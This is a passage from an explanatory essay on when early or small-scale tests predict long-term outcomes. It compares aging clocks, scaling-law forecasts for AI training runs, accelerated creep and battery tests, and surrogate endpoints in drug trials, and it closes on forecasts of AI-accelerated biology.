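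This doesn't show the clocks were wrong. An adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, so being three or four months younger should reduce it by only 2 or 3 per cent. DO-HEALTH was far too small to detect that. Later analyses found fewer falls and some other benefits, but researchers who examine many outcomes usually find a few that improved by chance.

The clocks also have practical problems. Higgins-Chen, Thrush and colleagues (2022) found that some widely used clocks could give ages up to nine years apart when the same blood sample was measured twice. They also developed versions that usually agreed within about a year and a half. Blood contains several types of cell with different methylation patterns, so a drug that changes the mix can shift the clock's reading without making any cell younger. Poganik and colleagues (2023) found that biological age rose after emergency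 surgery and during severe COVID-19, then fell again as patients recovered. Researchers running a trial could mistake such a recovery for rejuvenation, just as those testing solar panels can mistake a reversible loss for a permanent one.

None of these trials linked a treatment's effect on a clock to later disease or survival. Doing so would take very large trials. If 7.5 per cent of older people in a trial would die within five years without the drug, and the drug prevented a tenth of those deaths, researchers would need about 37,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. For the 2 or 3 per cent benefit that the DO-HEALTH clocks imply, they would need around 600,000. Each trial would validate the clock only for the drug tested.

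A trial is easier to run if it counts other outcomes besides deaths. The proposed TAME trial would give metformin, a common diabetes drug, or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for around six years. It would count new cases of heart disease, cancer and dementia as well as deaths, and together these are far more common than deaths alone. Its planners also want to collect blood samples so that researchers can later check whether the people whose aging clocks slowed on the drug were the ones who stayed well.

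## AI training runs: predicting large models from small ones

A full-scale training run is a slow, expensive experiment for AI researchers. A large language model contains billions of numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the main stage of training, computers adjust these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The largest runs use thousands of processors for weeks or months, so no company can do one for every idea. Researchers test most ideas on small-scale proxies, which are models with fewer parameters, trained on less text.

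Compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, plays the same role as temperature in an oven test. AI researchers measure results at several small amounts of compute and extrapolate to the full-scale run.

### The scaling law

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10 per cent would have a loss of 2.3 nats, and a better model would have a lower loss. Researchers often measure the loss on text kept out of the training data.

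As compute grows, the loss tends to fall along a simple curve, called a scaling law:

L = E + A/Cᵇ

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and b are constants fitted to the small runs. The constant b describes how strongly the loss responds to compute, much as an activation energy describes how strongly a reaction's rate responds to temperature.

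Suppose researchers train three small models, the second and third with 10 and 100 times the compute of the first. They want to predict a model with a million times the compute of the first. Two versions of the law could fit their results almost equally well:

| Compute | Loss if E = 1.7, A = 1.5, b = 0.10 | Loss if E = 1.9, A = 1.3, b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.200 | 3.200 |
| 10 | 2.891 | 2.886 |
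| 100 | 2.646 | 2.648 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.077 | 2.148 |

The two versions differ by at most 0.005 nats at the tested sizes, so a little random variation between runs could hide the difference. Their predictions for the large model are 0.07 nats apart. According to the first version, closing that gap would take five to six times as much compute.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model, which takes about 64 times the compute of the largest model they had fitted. But when they repeated the fit with different samples of 128 runs at each size, their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely, and their predictions for much larger models varied with them.

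### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI extrapolated much further to predict GPT-4's final loss, and the prediction was very accurate. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a scaling law to models that had each used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own computer code, which the company had kept out of the training data.

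OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would write short programs on the HumanEval test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The method needs small models that solve each problem at least occasionally, so it could not have predicted an ability that all the small models lacked.

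OpenAI's extrapolation by a factor of 10,000 went far beyond Evans's rule of ten. It worked because OpenAI had developed training methods that behave the same way at every size, which was a large part of the GPT-4 project. The company did not publish GPT-4's size, compute or training method, so nobody outside could repeat the prediction. Even so, it is better evidence than the Swansea researchers' match with old creep tests, because OpenAI made its forecast before the result was known.

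### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

AI developers had already drawn a wrong conclusion from small runs once. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from scaling experiments that developers with more compute should use most of it for larger models and relatively little for more training text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as how gradually the learning rate rises at the start of a run and which parameters are counted in a model's size.

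By then, developers had relied on Kaplan's rule and trained GPT-3 and other early models on too little text, much as people had relied on the extrapolation for Grade 122 steel before anyone corrected it. The two rules work about equally well in the range that Kaplan's group tested and diverge only at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at 2023 levels of compute, Kaplan's rule would need 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same result as the other rule.

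The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, can also need to change as a model grows. Each output of a network layer is a weighted sum of many inputs. If a layer is 32 times as wide and every parameter moves by the same amount in the same direction, the sum changes 32 times as much. A learning rate that works for a narrow model can therefore ruin the training of a wide one.

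*Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes a remedy called maximal update parametrization (muP). With the common optimiser Adam, muP divides the learning rate of the inner layers by their width and adjusts the other layers and the starting values to match. Each update then changes a layer's output by about the same amount at any width. In one test, researchers widened a small image-recognition network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer. Its best learning rate shifted about tenfold under the standard method but stayed the same under muP.

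Developers can therefore find good settings on a small model and copy them to a large one. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters, used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining the large model. The conversion comes from theory instead of a fitted curve, as did the speed of the tides in the San Francisco Bay model. The theory covers only width, but experiments support copying settings to deeper models or longer runs, with some caveats. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, do not transfer.

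Small models also need much more careful tuning than most researchers give them. Lourie and colleagues found no visible scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Of the combinations they chose at random, 7.9 per cent came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent for one with 134 million. Poor tuning may explain why earlier researchers concluded that small models were too erratic to follow scaling laws.

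### Reproducing large-run failures in small models

Large runs sometimes fail in ways that small runs with the same settings do not. Most language models are Transformers, whose attention layers score how relevant each token is to the others. In a Transformer for images with 22 billion parameters, these scores grew so large that training became unstable. The developers fixed this by normalising the quantities that produce the scores, which limits how large the scores can get.

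Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced this failure in small models by raising the learning rate (*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, 2023). The small models showed the same growth in attention scores, and the same fix worked. The team also reproduced a second known failure in a model with 2.4 million parameters.

The researchers then measured how the attention scores grew with model size and learning rate. They used the trend to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and it did when they trained it. They also found that the default value of a small constant in the AdamW optimiser can make updates too small as models grow.

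Like a highly accelerated life test, raising the learning rate uses harsh conditions to expose a weakness. GE's engineers could not check whether their compressor test caused the right kind of damage, whereas Wortsman and colleagues could compare the scores inside small and large models and try the same remedy on both. Their study covers only failures that develop slowly, not the sudden jumps in loss that also interrupt large runs.

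### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

A model's loss is only an early indicator of what users care about, which is what the model can do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often scores improved predictably as loss fell. Only 18 (39 per cent) followed a smooth curve. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

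The 39 per cent comes from one set of models and tasks, and a task can look predictable in one study but not in another. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean trend in a second, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore become predictable with better experiments.

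*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent and no other answer more than 25 per cent, while a larger model gives the right answer 40 per cent but one wrong answer 45 per cent. The small model scores one on the question and the larger model scores zero, even though the larger model gives the right answer a higher probability. To predict the score, researchers would have to predict how every answer's probability changes as models grow.

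Measurable changes inside a model may still precede a sudden improvement. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined saved versions of five small public Pythia models. After about 1.1 billion tokens of training, the models could barely copy a repeated sequence, but a component that attends to the previous token was already about ten times as active as at the start. By the next saved version, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the models copied well. In four of the five, this component's activity signaled the improvement earlier than the loss did.

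The signal is a little like the change in voltage that Severson and colleagues found in batteries before their capacity fell. They could test that change on cells that failed at very different times, whereas all five Pythia models learned to copy at the same point. Researchers also knew which component of the models to watch, which they usually would not know for a new ability.

### Optimisers that seem to lose their advantage

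An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes in its parameters. AdamW has long been the standard, but many researchers have claimed that newer optimisers are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the amount of text that Chinchilla scaling recommends. They tuned each optimiser separately on models of up to about 500 million parameters and extrapolated the best settings to the largest size.

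Much of the claimed speed advantage of alternatives to AdamW came from poor settings for AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that larger size, they also no longer improved scores on other tests. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one of the leading alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

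Stopping every run halfway to save compute could also have led a researcher to pick the wrong optimiser. Some optimisers reduced the loss quickly at first and then levelled off, and the ranking could change near the end of a run as the learning rate fell.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the settings, rather than the optimisers, had stopped working at larger sizes. They worked out muP rules for Muon and two similar optimisers and found a steady speedup of about 1.4 times in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without those rules, the speedup quickly disappeared.

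Small errors in loss make this dispute hard to settle. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2 per cent change in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent change in compute. On that basis, speedups of 1.4 and 1.1 differ by only about 1.2 per cent in loss, and slightly poor settings could account for all of that difference. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues' explanation therefore seems plausible, though neither group trained a model anywhere near the largest sizes. Kimi K2, a far larger model, was trained with a version of Muon, which shows that Muon can work at that scale but not how AdamW would have compared.

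### Improvements that grow with scale

Small runs can also make an improvement look less valuable than it is. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find where that gain came from by removing improvements from a small model one at a time. Most of the improvements had cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, so together they cut compute by only a factor of 7.9.

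To explain the rest, the researchers compared Transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that Transformers replaced. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The Transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew, so their advantage widened.

| Point of comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a Transformer |
|---|---|
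| Loss of 3.4 | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 2.5 | 29 times |
| 2017 levels of compute (extrapolated) | about 77 times |
| 2023 levels of compute (extrapolated, with Kaplan's rule for the Transformer) | 352 times |

Adding the switch to Chinchilla scaling and the smaller improvements brought the total gain at 2023 levels of compute to about 3,360 times. The two changes that depend on scale accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount of compute for a language model, the total gain might be only about 20 times.

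These large figures are extrapolated from small runs. Training a Transformer with 29 million parameters on the usual 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ operations, while the 2023 figure is calculated for 1.3 × 10²², about 100,000 times as many. Over that range, the result is sensitive to the fitted exponent for the LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might make LSTMs scale better. Their conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale still held when the gap between the two exponents changed by 25 per cent, so it is more reliable than the exact multipliers.

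NIMS's short creep tests favoured a steel whose advantage later disappeared. A laboratory that tested only tiny models could make the opposite mistake and reject a design that would be much better at full scale. This matters in the debate over how far limited compute would hold back automated AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that developers have found algorithms suited to large scale, but suggests that they did so because they were scaling up. Researchers with less compute might have found more improvements that work in small models.

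### Choosing training data

Developers also choose the training text for a large model by testing many mixtures of websites, books and code on small ones. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that this relies on the ranking of the mixtures staying the same as models grow. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny models are unreliable for predicting harder abilities, such as mathematics and coding, because they haven't had enough training to learn them.

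Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, identified one reason why these tests fail. Good text is scarce, so a long run has to repeat it. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent text and plans a run of 8 billion tokens, with 10 per cent from the excellent text. The full run will go through that text eight times. A trial run one-sixteenth as long would use only half of the text, and only once. The trial would not show the harm from repetition, so a developer who relied on it would put far too much of the excellent text into the full run.

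Researchers can correct for this by shrinking the supply of excellent text in proportion to the run. A trial with one-sixteenth of that text then goes through it eight times, as the full run does. Zhou and colleagues used this method to predict the best share of ordinary web text for a model with 1.17 billion parameters to within 10 percentage points. An uncorrected trial of the same length was off by 85 points.

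The reduction in tokens is smaller than that comparison suggests. Extending the trend from two uncorrected trials of different lengths gave an error of 9 points. That took 19 per cent of the full run's tokens, compared with about 6 per cent with the correction, so the correction reduced token use by roughly a factor of three. On the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, a single corrected trial did worse than an uncorrected one.

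This mismatch resembles the problem with rapid battery tests, which speed up cycling but not calendar ageing. It is easier to avoid in training runs, because researchers can choose how much of each kind of text to include. But even when a small run repeats its text as often as the large one, the best number of repetitions can depend on model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that 36 passes through a Wikipedia-based dataset worked better than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but worse for one with 80 million.

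The learning rate can also change the ranking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a slight increase reversed the order of two versions of the same dataset. Teams often use identical settings for every dataset to keep the comparison fair, but each dataset has its own best settings, which the developers of the large model will look for later. Small models are better for comparing data when trained with a very low learning rate, although this would make them poor products. When Wang and colleagues used a rate at least 30 times lower than usual, the small models' ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from well-tuned models with a billion parameters.

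### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful approaches more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time studying how the results improve with compute. They described the share of problems solved with an S-shaped curve:

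R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (M/C)ᴮ]

R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches, M is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run and accurately predicted its performance up to 100,000.

Some methods that led early had lower ceilings and fell behind later, but researchers could often predict this from the fitted curves. Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. The forecasts worked best for stable methods, and some methods broke down after a few thousand hours.

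These forecasts reach only about twice as far as the data, compared with 10,000 times for GPT-4's loss, but they can still fail if researchers choose the wrong curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training and checked them against results up to step 350. One curve kept rising with the logarithm of compute and the other levelled off, but they were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After step 200, a model trained on mathematics followed the rising curve more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

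It may be easier to predict which model will gain most from reinforcement learning. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a short, deliberately harsh run that measures how many steps a model takes to collapse. This test ranked seven models in the same order as full reinforcement learning did, using 5.6 times fewer tokens. Pretraining loss is also a useful predictor. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss performed better after reinforcement learning, and that this relationship became more consistent with more reinforcement learning.

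### Repeating runs and checking forecasts

AI researchers have some advantages over the engineers who test steel or batteries. Steel varies from batch to batch, but an AI researcher can copy a model's code, data and settings exactly and change one thing at a time. Small runs also take so little compute that researchers can do huge numbers of them. When the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute rises with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters takes about as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,000 with 4 million. The smallest models train in under an hour on a single processor, and a laboratory with enough processors can train thousands of them at once.

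Lourie and colleagues used this advantage in their 2026 study to revisit whether a Transformer should normalise its signals before or after each main step, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They ran more than 1,500 small models, which together used about as much compute as five runs with a billion parameters. Normalising first was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes they tested, which agrees with current practice. But they already knew the accepted answer, and their scaling laws alone didn't settle the question. When they allowed the two designs to have different irreducible losses, the laws predicted that normalising afterwards would eventually perform better.

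Full-scale results also arrive much sooner for AI models than for steel. OpenAI could check its GPT-4 forecast when the training run ended, whereas a creep forecast may take 11 years or more to check. But a company trains few models at full scale and usually changes many things between them, so each result provides little evidence about any single choice.

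## What separates the predictions that held from those that failed

Some early predictions held and others failed, and several of the seven fields had both kinds. The table gives at least one prediction from each field. For AI models, the full-scale run replaces real-time data.

| Prediction | Way of learning early | Time saved or acceleration factor | Real-time check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
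| Chips: failures over nearly nine years | 1,000 hours at 125 °C | 78 | Parts that customers returned | Usually holds for familiar designs |
| GE compressor: five years of use | Two months of heat and pressure | 30, assumed | Customers' refrigerators | Failed; GE replaced over a million |
| Plutonium: changes over 60 years or more | Faster-decaying isotope | 16 | Natural samples up to 44 years old | Mostly held, though new effects appeared after 2010 |
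| Grade 122 steel: strength after 11 years | Hotter, shorter tests | About 150 by the short tests, 20 by the long ones | Longer tests and a pipe leak | Failed; regulators cut the rating twice |
| AAA backsheet: survival outdoors | Separate tests of heat, moisture and light | None established | Panels outdoors for 4 to 7 years | Failed; over 90% cracked |
| TOPCon solar panels: ultraviolet loss | Strong lamps | More than a year's dose, given indoors | Panels outdoors for up to 28 months | Held, if panels got bright light before measurement |
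| Batteries: cycle life | First 100 cycles | About 10 | Cells that ran until they wore out | Held, with about 9% error |
| Batteries: storage life | Storage at 45 and 60 °C | Depends on temperature | Cells stored at 24 °C | Failed; forecast 128 weeks, actual life 231 |
| Experimental capsule: a year's breakdown | Five weeks of heat and humidity | About 10 | One year at 25 °C | Held so far |
| Heart-rhythm drugs: fewer deaths | Fewer extra heartbeats | No factor | Placebo-controlled trial | Failed; deaths more than doubled |
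| HIV drugs: less illness and death | Viral load | 48 weeks instead of years | Trials and ten years of follow-up | Held |
| GPT-4: final loss | Smaller models | 10,000 times less compute | The full training run | Held |
| Kaplan's rule: best model size | Small models | Varied | Another group's later runs | Failed; models got too little text |

The size of the shortcut doesn't explain which predictions held. The GPT-4 prediction relied on by far the largest shortcut and held, while GE's relied on a much smaller one and failed. Other conditions explain more, though each has exceptions.

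### The same failure in the test and in use

A test can predict how long a product will last only if it causes the same failure that would end the product's life in use. ASTM, an American standards organisation, calls this assumption "crucial to the validity of the final estimate". The tests on the AAA backsheet and Grade 122 steel clearly didn't do this. The separate tests never cracked the backsheet, and the short tests broke the steel before its structure had softened.

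Heating a material to speed up a test can hide a way it fails at lower temperatures, as happened with Grade 91 steel. Ductile steel narrows before it breaks. Kimura, Taniuchi and colleagues (2025) found in *Creep data sheet for 9Cr-1Mo-V-Nb steel tubes, plates and pipe* that specimens that broke within 10,000 hours could lose more than 80 per cent of their cross-section first. In longer tests between 600 and 675 °C, the figure dropped sharply, at worst to below 20 per cent. There was no such drop at 700 and 725 °C. Testing only at those two temperatures would have given quick results but no sign that the steel could become brittle.

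A prediction can still fail when the test causes the right kind of damage. GE's test wore the bearings, but not enough for any prototype to break down. Intel's engineers knew how voltage ages a chip, but some customers' processors ran at voltages the engineers hadn't intended. An early stage of the right damage may, however, be enough for a prediction. Severson's battery model, for example, worked on cells that were nowhere near failing.

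### One process or several

Escobar and Meeker explain that a simple formula can describe a complicated process if one step controls the overall rate. When several steps affect the rate, the direction of the formula's error depends on whether they compete or occur in sequence.

Competing reactions tend to make the predicted life too long, as they did for neoprene, while steps that follow one another can make it too short. Suppose a part fails only after two such steps, which take 9 days and 1 day in the oven. In use, the first step is 5 times slower and takes 45 days, and the second is 50 times slower and takes 50 days. An engineer who assumes the whole process slows fivefold predicts 50 days, but the part lasts 95. Underestimating the life is the safer error. The forecast for the stored Panasonic batteries was also too short, although researchers haven't established why.

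Plutonium and HIV fit the condition well, because radioactive decay causes most of the damage to plutonium and the virus causes the disease. Chips can fail in several ways, but their makers deal with this by testing for each one separately. GPT-4's loss fits worst, because nobody had identified a single process that sets how fast the loss falls. OpenAI relied instead on a curve that had fitted many smaller models. It seems that a regular enough pattern can support a prediction without an explanation, as long as nothing new happens at the next size.

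### Processes that the test leaves behind

Running a test faster is safe if the damage depends only on the number of cycles. In a 1979 experiment that Escobar and Meeker cite, raising the frequency of an alternating voltage from 60 to 412 hertz shortened the life of electrical insulation by a factor of about 6.9, in proportion to the frequency. But there is usually a limit to how fast a test can run. Metal-fatigue tests often run at 10 to 50 cycles a second, and even at 50 they need about 23 days to reach 100 million cycles. Going faster can heat the metal and change how many cycles it survives.

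Rapid cycling doesn't speed up a battery's calendar ageing, so it poorly predicts how long the battery will last in a private car. The plutonium study didn't speed up every process either, including the decay of plutonium-241, but this did little harm because the researchers could calculate the effects. An accelerated test therefore doesn't have to speed up all processes equally. Escobar and Meeker recommend modelling the important steps individually, which is possible if researchers can observe each one. A prediction is at risk when nobody has measured one of the slow processes.

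### Earlier results from similar things

The condition that best separates the successes from the failures is having data on cases that had already reached the predicted outcome. Most of the successes in the table had such data. Chipmakers had failed parts, Severson had worn-out battery cells, HIV researchers had followed patients until they fell ill, and OpenAI had fully trained small models. Plutonium is a partial exception, because the oldest naturally aged samples were much younger than the 85 years that the laboratories forecast. GE had no comparable data for its powder-metal parts.

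But it is hard to know beforehand which things are similar enough. Pfizer had excellent evidence from statins that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks, yet its drug torcetrapib lowered LDL and caused more heart attacks. Kimura and colleagues found that time to rupture varied about tenfold even between batches of Grade 91 steel that all met the specification. Two of the weak batches contained delta ferrite, a different crystal form of iron.

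Long-term results also make the choice of formula less important. Kimura and colleagues analysed 452 rupture results for Grade 91 in six ways. For 100,000 hours at 600 °C, the four methods that fitted one curve to all the data gave strengths of 83 to 87 MPa and the two that split the data gave 78 MPa, a difference of about 10 per cent. For Grade 122 pipe, extending the short-range formula to the same time and temperature gave a strength about 30 per cent too high.

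### Rare events, thresholds and patients

Some outcomes are hard to predict early even when researchers understand the process. Ritonavir's second crystal form needed only one rare event to start forming, and a small test could easily miss that event.

Changes beyond a threshold are easier to predict when researchers already have examples of them. Many of Severson's cells lost capacity suddenly, but the model could predict their lifetimes because other cells had already gone through the same decline and there were early signs of it in the voltage. Nobody has seen plutonium reach such a threshold, so researchers don't know what the early signs would be.

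Drugs can also do harm that the surrogate doesn't measure, as torcetrapib and the heart-rhythm drugs did. LDL and viral load were reliable surrogates where they measured a cause of the disease and trials had already confirmed the benefit of similar drugs.

### The rule of ten

Evans's rule works fairly well as a starting assumption for a new product, but some larger factors are sound and some smaller ones aren't. The larger factors that held each had their own justification. The plutonium researchers calculated their factor of 16 from half-lives. Gillen's group measured nitrile rubber's factor of 725 at both ends of the range and at several temperatures in between. Chipmakers rely on decades of experience with the same failure mechanisms. GPT-4's factor of 10,000 is a ratio of compute, not time, so the comparison is loose, but OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave the same way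 at every size.

Service-aged steel is a useful test of the rule because researchers could measure how uncertain the acceleration factor was. In *Temperature dependence of creep rupture life of long-term serviced Grade 91 steel*, Yaguchi, Kanai and Tamura (2025) took specimens from steam pipes used for up to 148,000 hours (17 years). If a specimen breaks after 10,000 hours at 650 °C, the Larson–Miller formula gives a life at 600 °C of 60,000 hours when its constant C is 10 and 890,000 hours when C is 30. In their welds, C was between about 16 and 21, which narrows the range to 140,000 to 270,000 hours. The acceleration factor is therefore between 14 and 27, which is above ten, but many engineers could accept that uncertainty.

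By contrast, Escobar and Meeker's acceleration factor of 491 for an electronic device depends on an estimated activation energy of 1.2 eV. An error of 0.1 eV in that estimate would change the result by a factor of about 1.7, and a slightly different formula raises it from 491 to 586. They calculated it to illustrate how to plan a test and did not compare it with devices in use.

Evans's rule limits how much faster a test may run, but engineers also need to limit how far they extrapolate beyond their longest test. In *Development of 500,000-hour material strength standards of 9Cr-1Mo-V steel*, Kimura (2024) puts the limit for creep at about three times the length of the longest test. LED makers allow six times, and the draft rules for medicines allow two. In 1982 the longest test of Grade 91 had lasted 20,000 hours, so Kimura's limit would have allowed a prediction for only 60,000 hours, while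 designers wanted one for 100,000. Yaguchi and colleagues report leaks at welds after about 33,000 hours in Grade 122 pipes and 65,000 in Grade 91.

Designers of new high-temperature reactors want a 60-year life, or about 500,000 hours, which would require 19 years of creep tests under this stricter limit. The American code adopted 500,000-hour values for Grade 91 steel in 2019, and the US nuclear regulator endorsed them in 2023, decades after the first tests of the steel began.

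### Ranking, rejecting and certifying

How accurate a prediction has to be depends on its purpose. A test that ranks candidates can overestimate every lifetime twofold and still put them in the right order. A test that rejects bad candidates has to expose faults that would matter in use, but researchers may accept rejecting a few good ones. Certifying a lifetime is much harder, because the predicted lifetime has to be right even for the weakest units and the harshest use.

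| Early test | Ranking or rejecting | Certifying a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cycles of fast charging | Ranked nine charging protocols well | Tended to overestimate how long the cells would last |
| Solar qualification tests | Rejected many designs with known faults | Passed a backsheet that cracked within seven years |
| A few weeks of hot, humid storage for medicines | Lets companies compare recipes | Can't replace long-term studies |

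PV Tech's *The hidden cause of module degradation* explains that the solar tests were originally meant to catch failures soon after manufacture. It also estimates that cutting a panel's expected life from 25 to 20 years raises the cost of its electricity by more than 20 per cent, so buyers have a strong reason to want a lifetime forecast, which these tests can't give. Drug companies can't be sure how far a model will count towards certification. GMP-Verlag (2025) noted that the draft stability rules described modelling as "not intended to replace long-term stability studies" but elsewhere suggested that it might justify greater extrapolation.

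Ranking can fail too, if the errors differ between candidates. Short creep tests favoured a martensitic steel whose advantage later disappeared, and a design can look worse in tiny AI models than it would at full scale. A large search also tends to select candidates whose test results were too good by luck. If lifetimes and test errors both follow bell curves of the same width, a candidate that appears to last ten years longer than average will typically last only five years longer. The winner of a search therefore needs a fresh test before anyone relies on its predicted lifetime. Attia's team did this by testing nine of its charging protocols to the end of the batteries' lives.

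### Checking a prediction about something new

The only way to fully check an acceleration factor for a new material is to measure how long the material lasts in use. For a solar panel, that result may come long after the manufacturer has stopped making the design. Engineers trust an accelerated test because it worked for earlier products, but the more a new product differs from those, the less that record applies. Engineers have several ways to address this problem, but all of them have limits.

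New products may often fail in the same ways as old ones. To check this, engineers have to compare the underlying damage as well as the final failure. Owen-Bellini and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, such as cracking, from the chemical and structural changes that cause it, because an unrealistic test might also crack a solar panel's backsheet. Their check required panels damaged in the field, which don't exist for a new material. Without such panels, engineers can show that the material resists known types of failure, but they can't rule out new ones.

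Physical theory can supply an acceleration factor before anyone has field results. Half-lives supplied one for plutonium, and muP does something similar for the learning rates of AI models. But a theory covers only certain processes. The half-lives gave the rate of damage in spiked plutonium but not the temperature at which repair would keep up with it, and muP's theory covers a model's width but not its depth. Escobar and Meeker consider detailed physical or chemical knowledge the best justification for extrapolating, but note that engineers often lack it, along with the time and money to acquire it.

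A shorter test can reveal late failures if the samples have already aged in service. Some of Yaguchi's welds had been in service for about 117,000 hours. The researchers used constants from tests that lasted several hundred hours to estimate how long these welds would survive at 600 °C and close to their working stress, and new results agreed reasonably well. This is good evidence that the method can predict the remaining life of old pipes with similar welds. The evidence doesn't extend to new Grade 91, which responds to temperature less regularly, and a newly invented steel has no old samples to test.

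Very precise measurements can partly make up for that. *In Their Own Words* (Migliori, 2016) describes how Migliori's team at Los Alamos measured the frequencies at which a piece of plutonium rings, to about one part in 100 million. They could detect ordinary plutonium ageing within hours, which he saw as a way around the difficulty of interpreting spiked metal. After about eight years at room temperature, the plutonium's bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, was changing by 0.2 per cent a year, about 70 times as fast as the plutonium was decaying. Such measurements show how fast a material is changing now, but they can't rule out a sudden change later.

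Designers can also choose materials or methods that are easier to predict, as OpenAI did with its training methods. For physical products, this may mean giving up some performance. Power companies could have stayed with carbon steel, whose structure changes slowly and whose long-term strength is easier to forecast, but they could not have used the hotter steam that made the newer steels worth using.

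## What this means for AI speedups in laboratory science and medicine

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecasts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speedup. Those 5 to 10 years begin once there is "powerful AI", which he describes as millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

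Amodei lists the speed of the outside world as the first limit on AI-driven progress. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year.

Amodei's case for a tenfold speedup depends on a small number of major discoveries. He estimates that about one a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Some of these discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei also thinks most such discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once.

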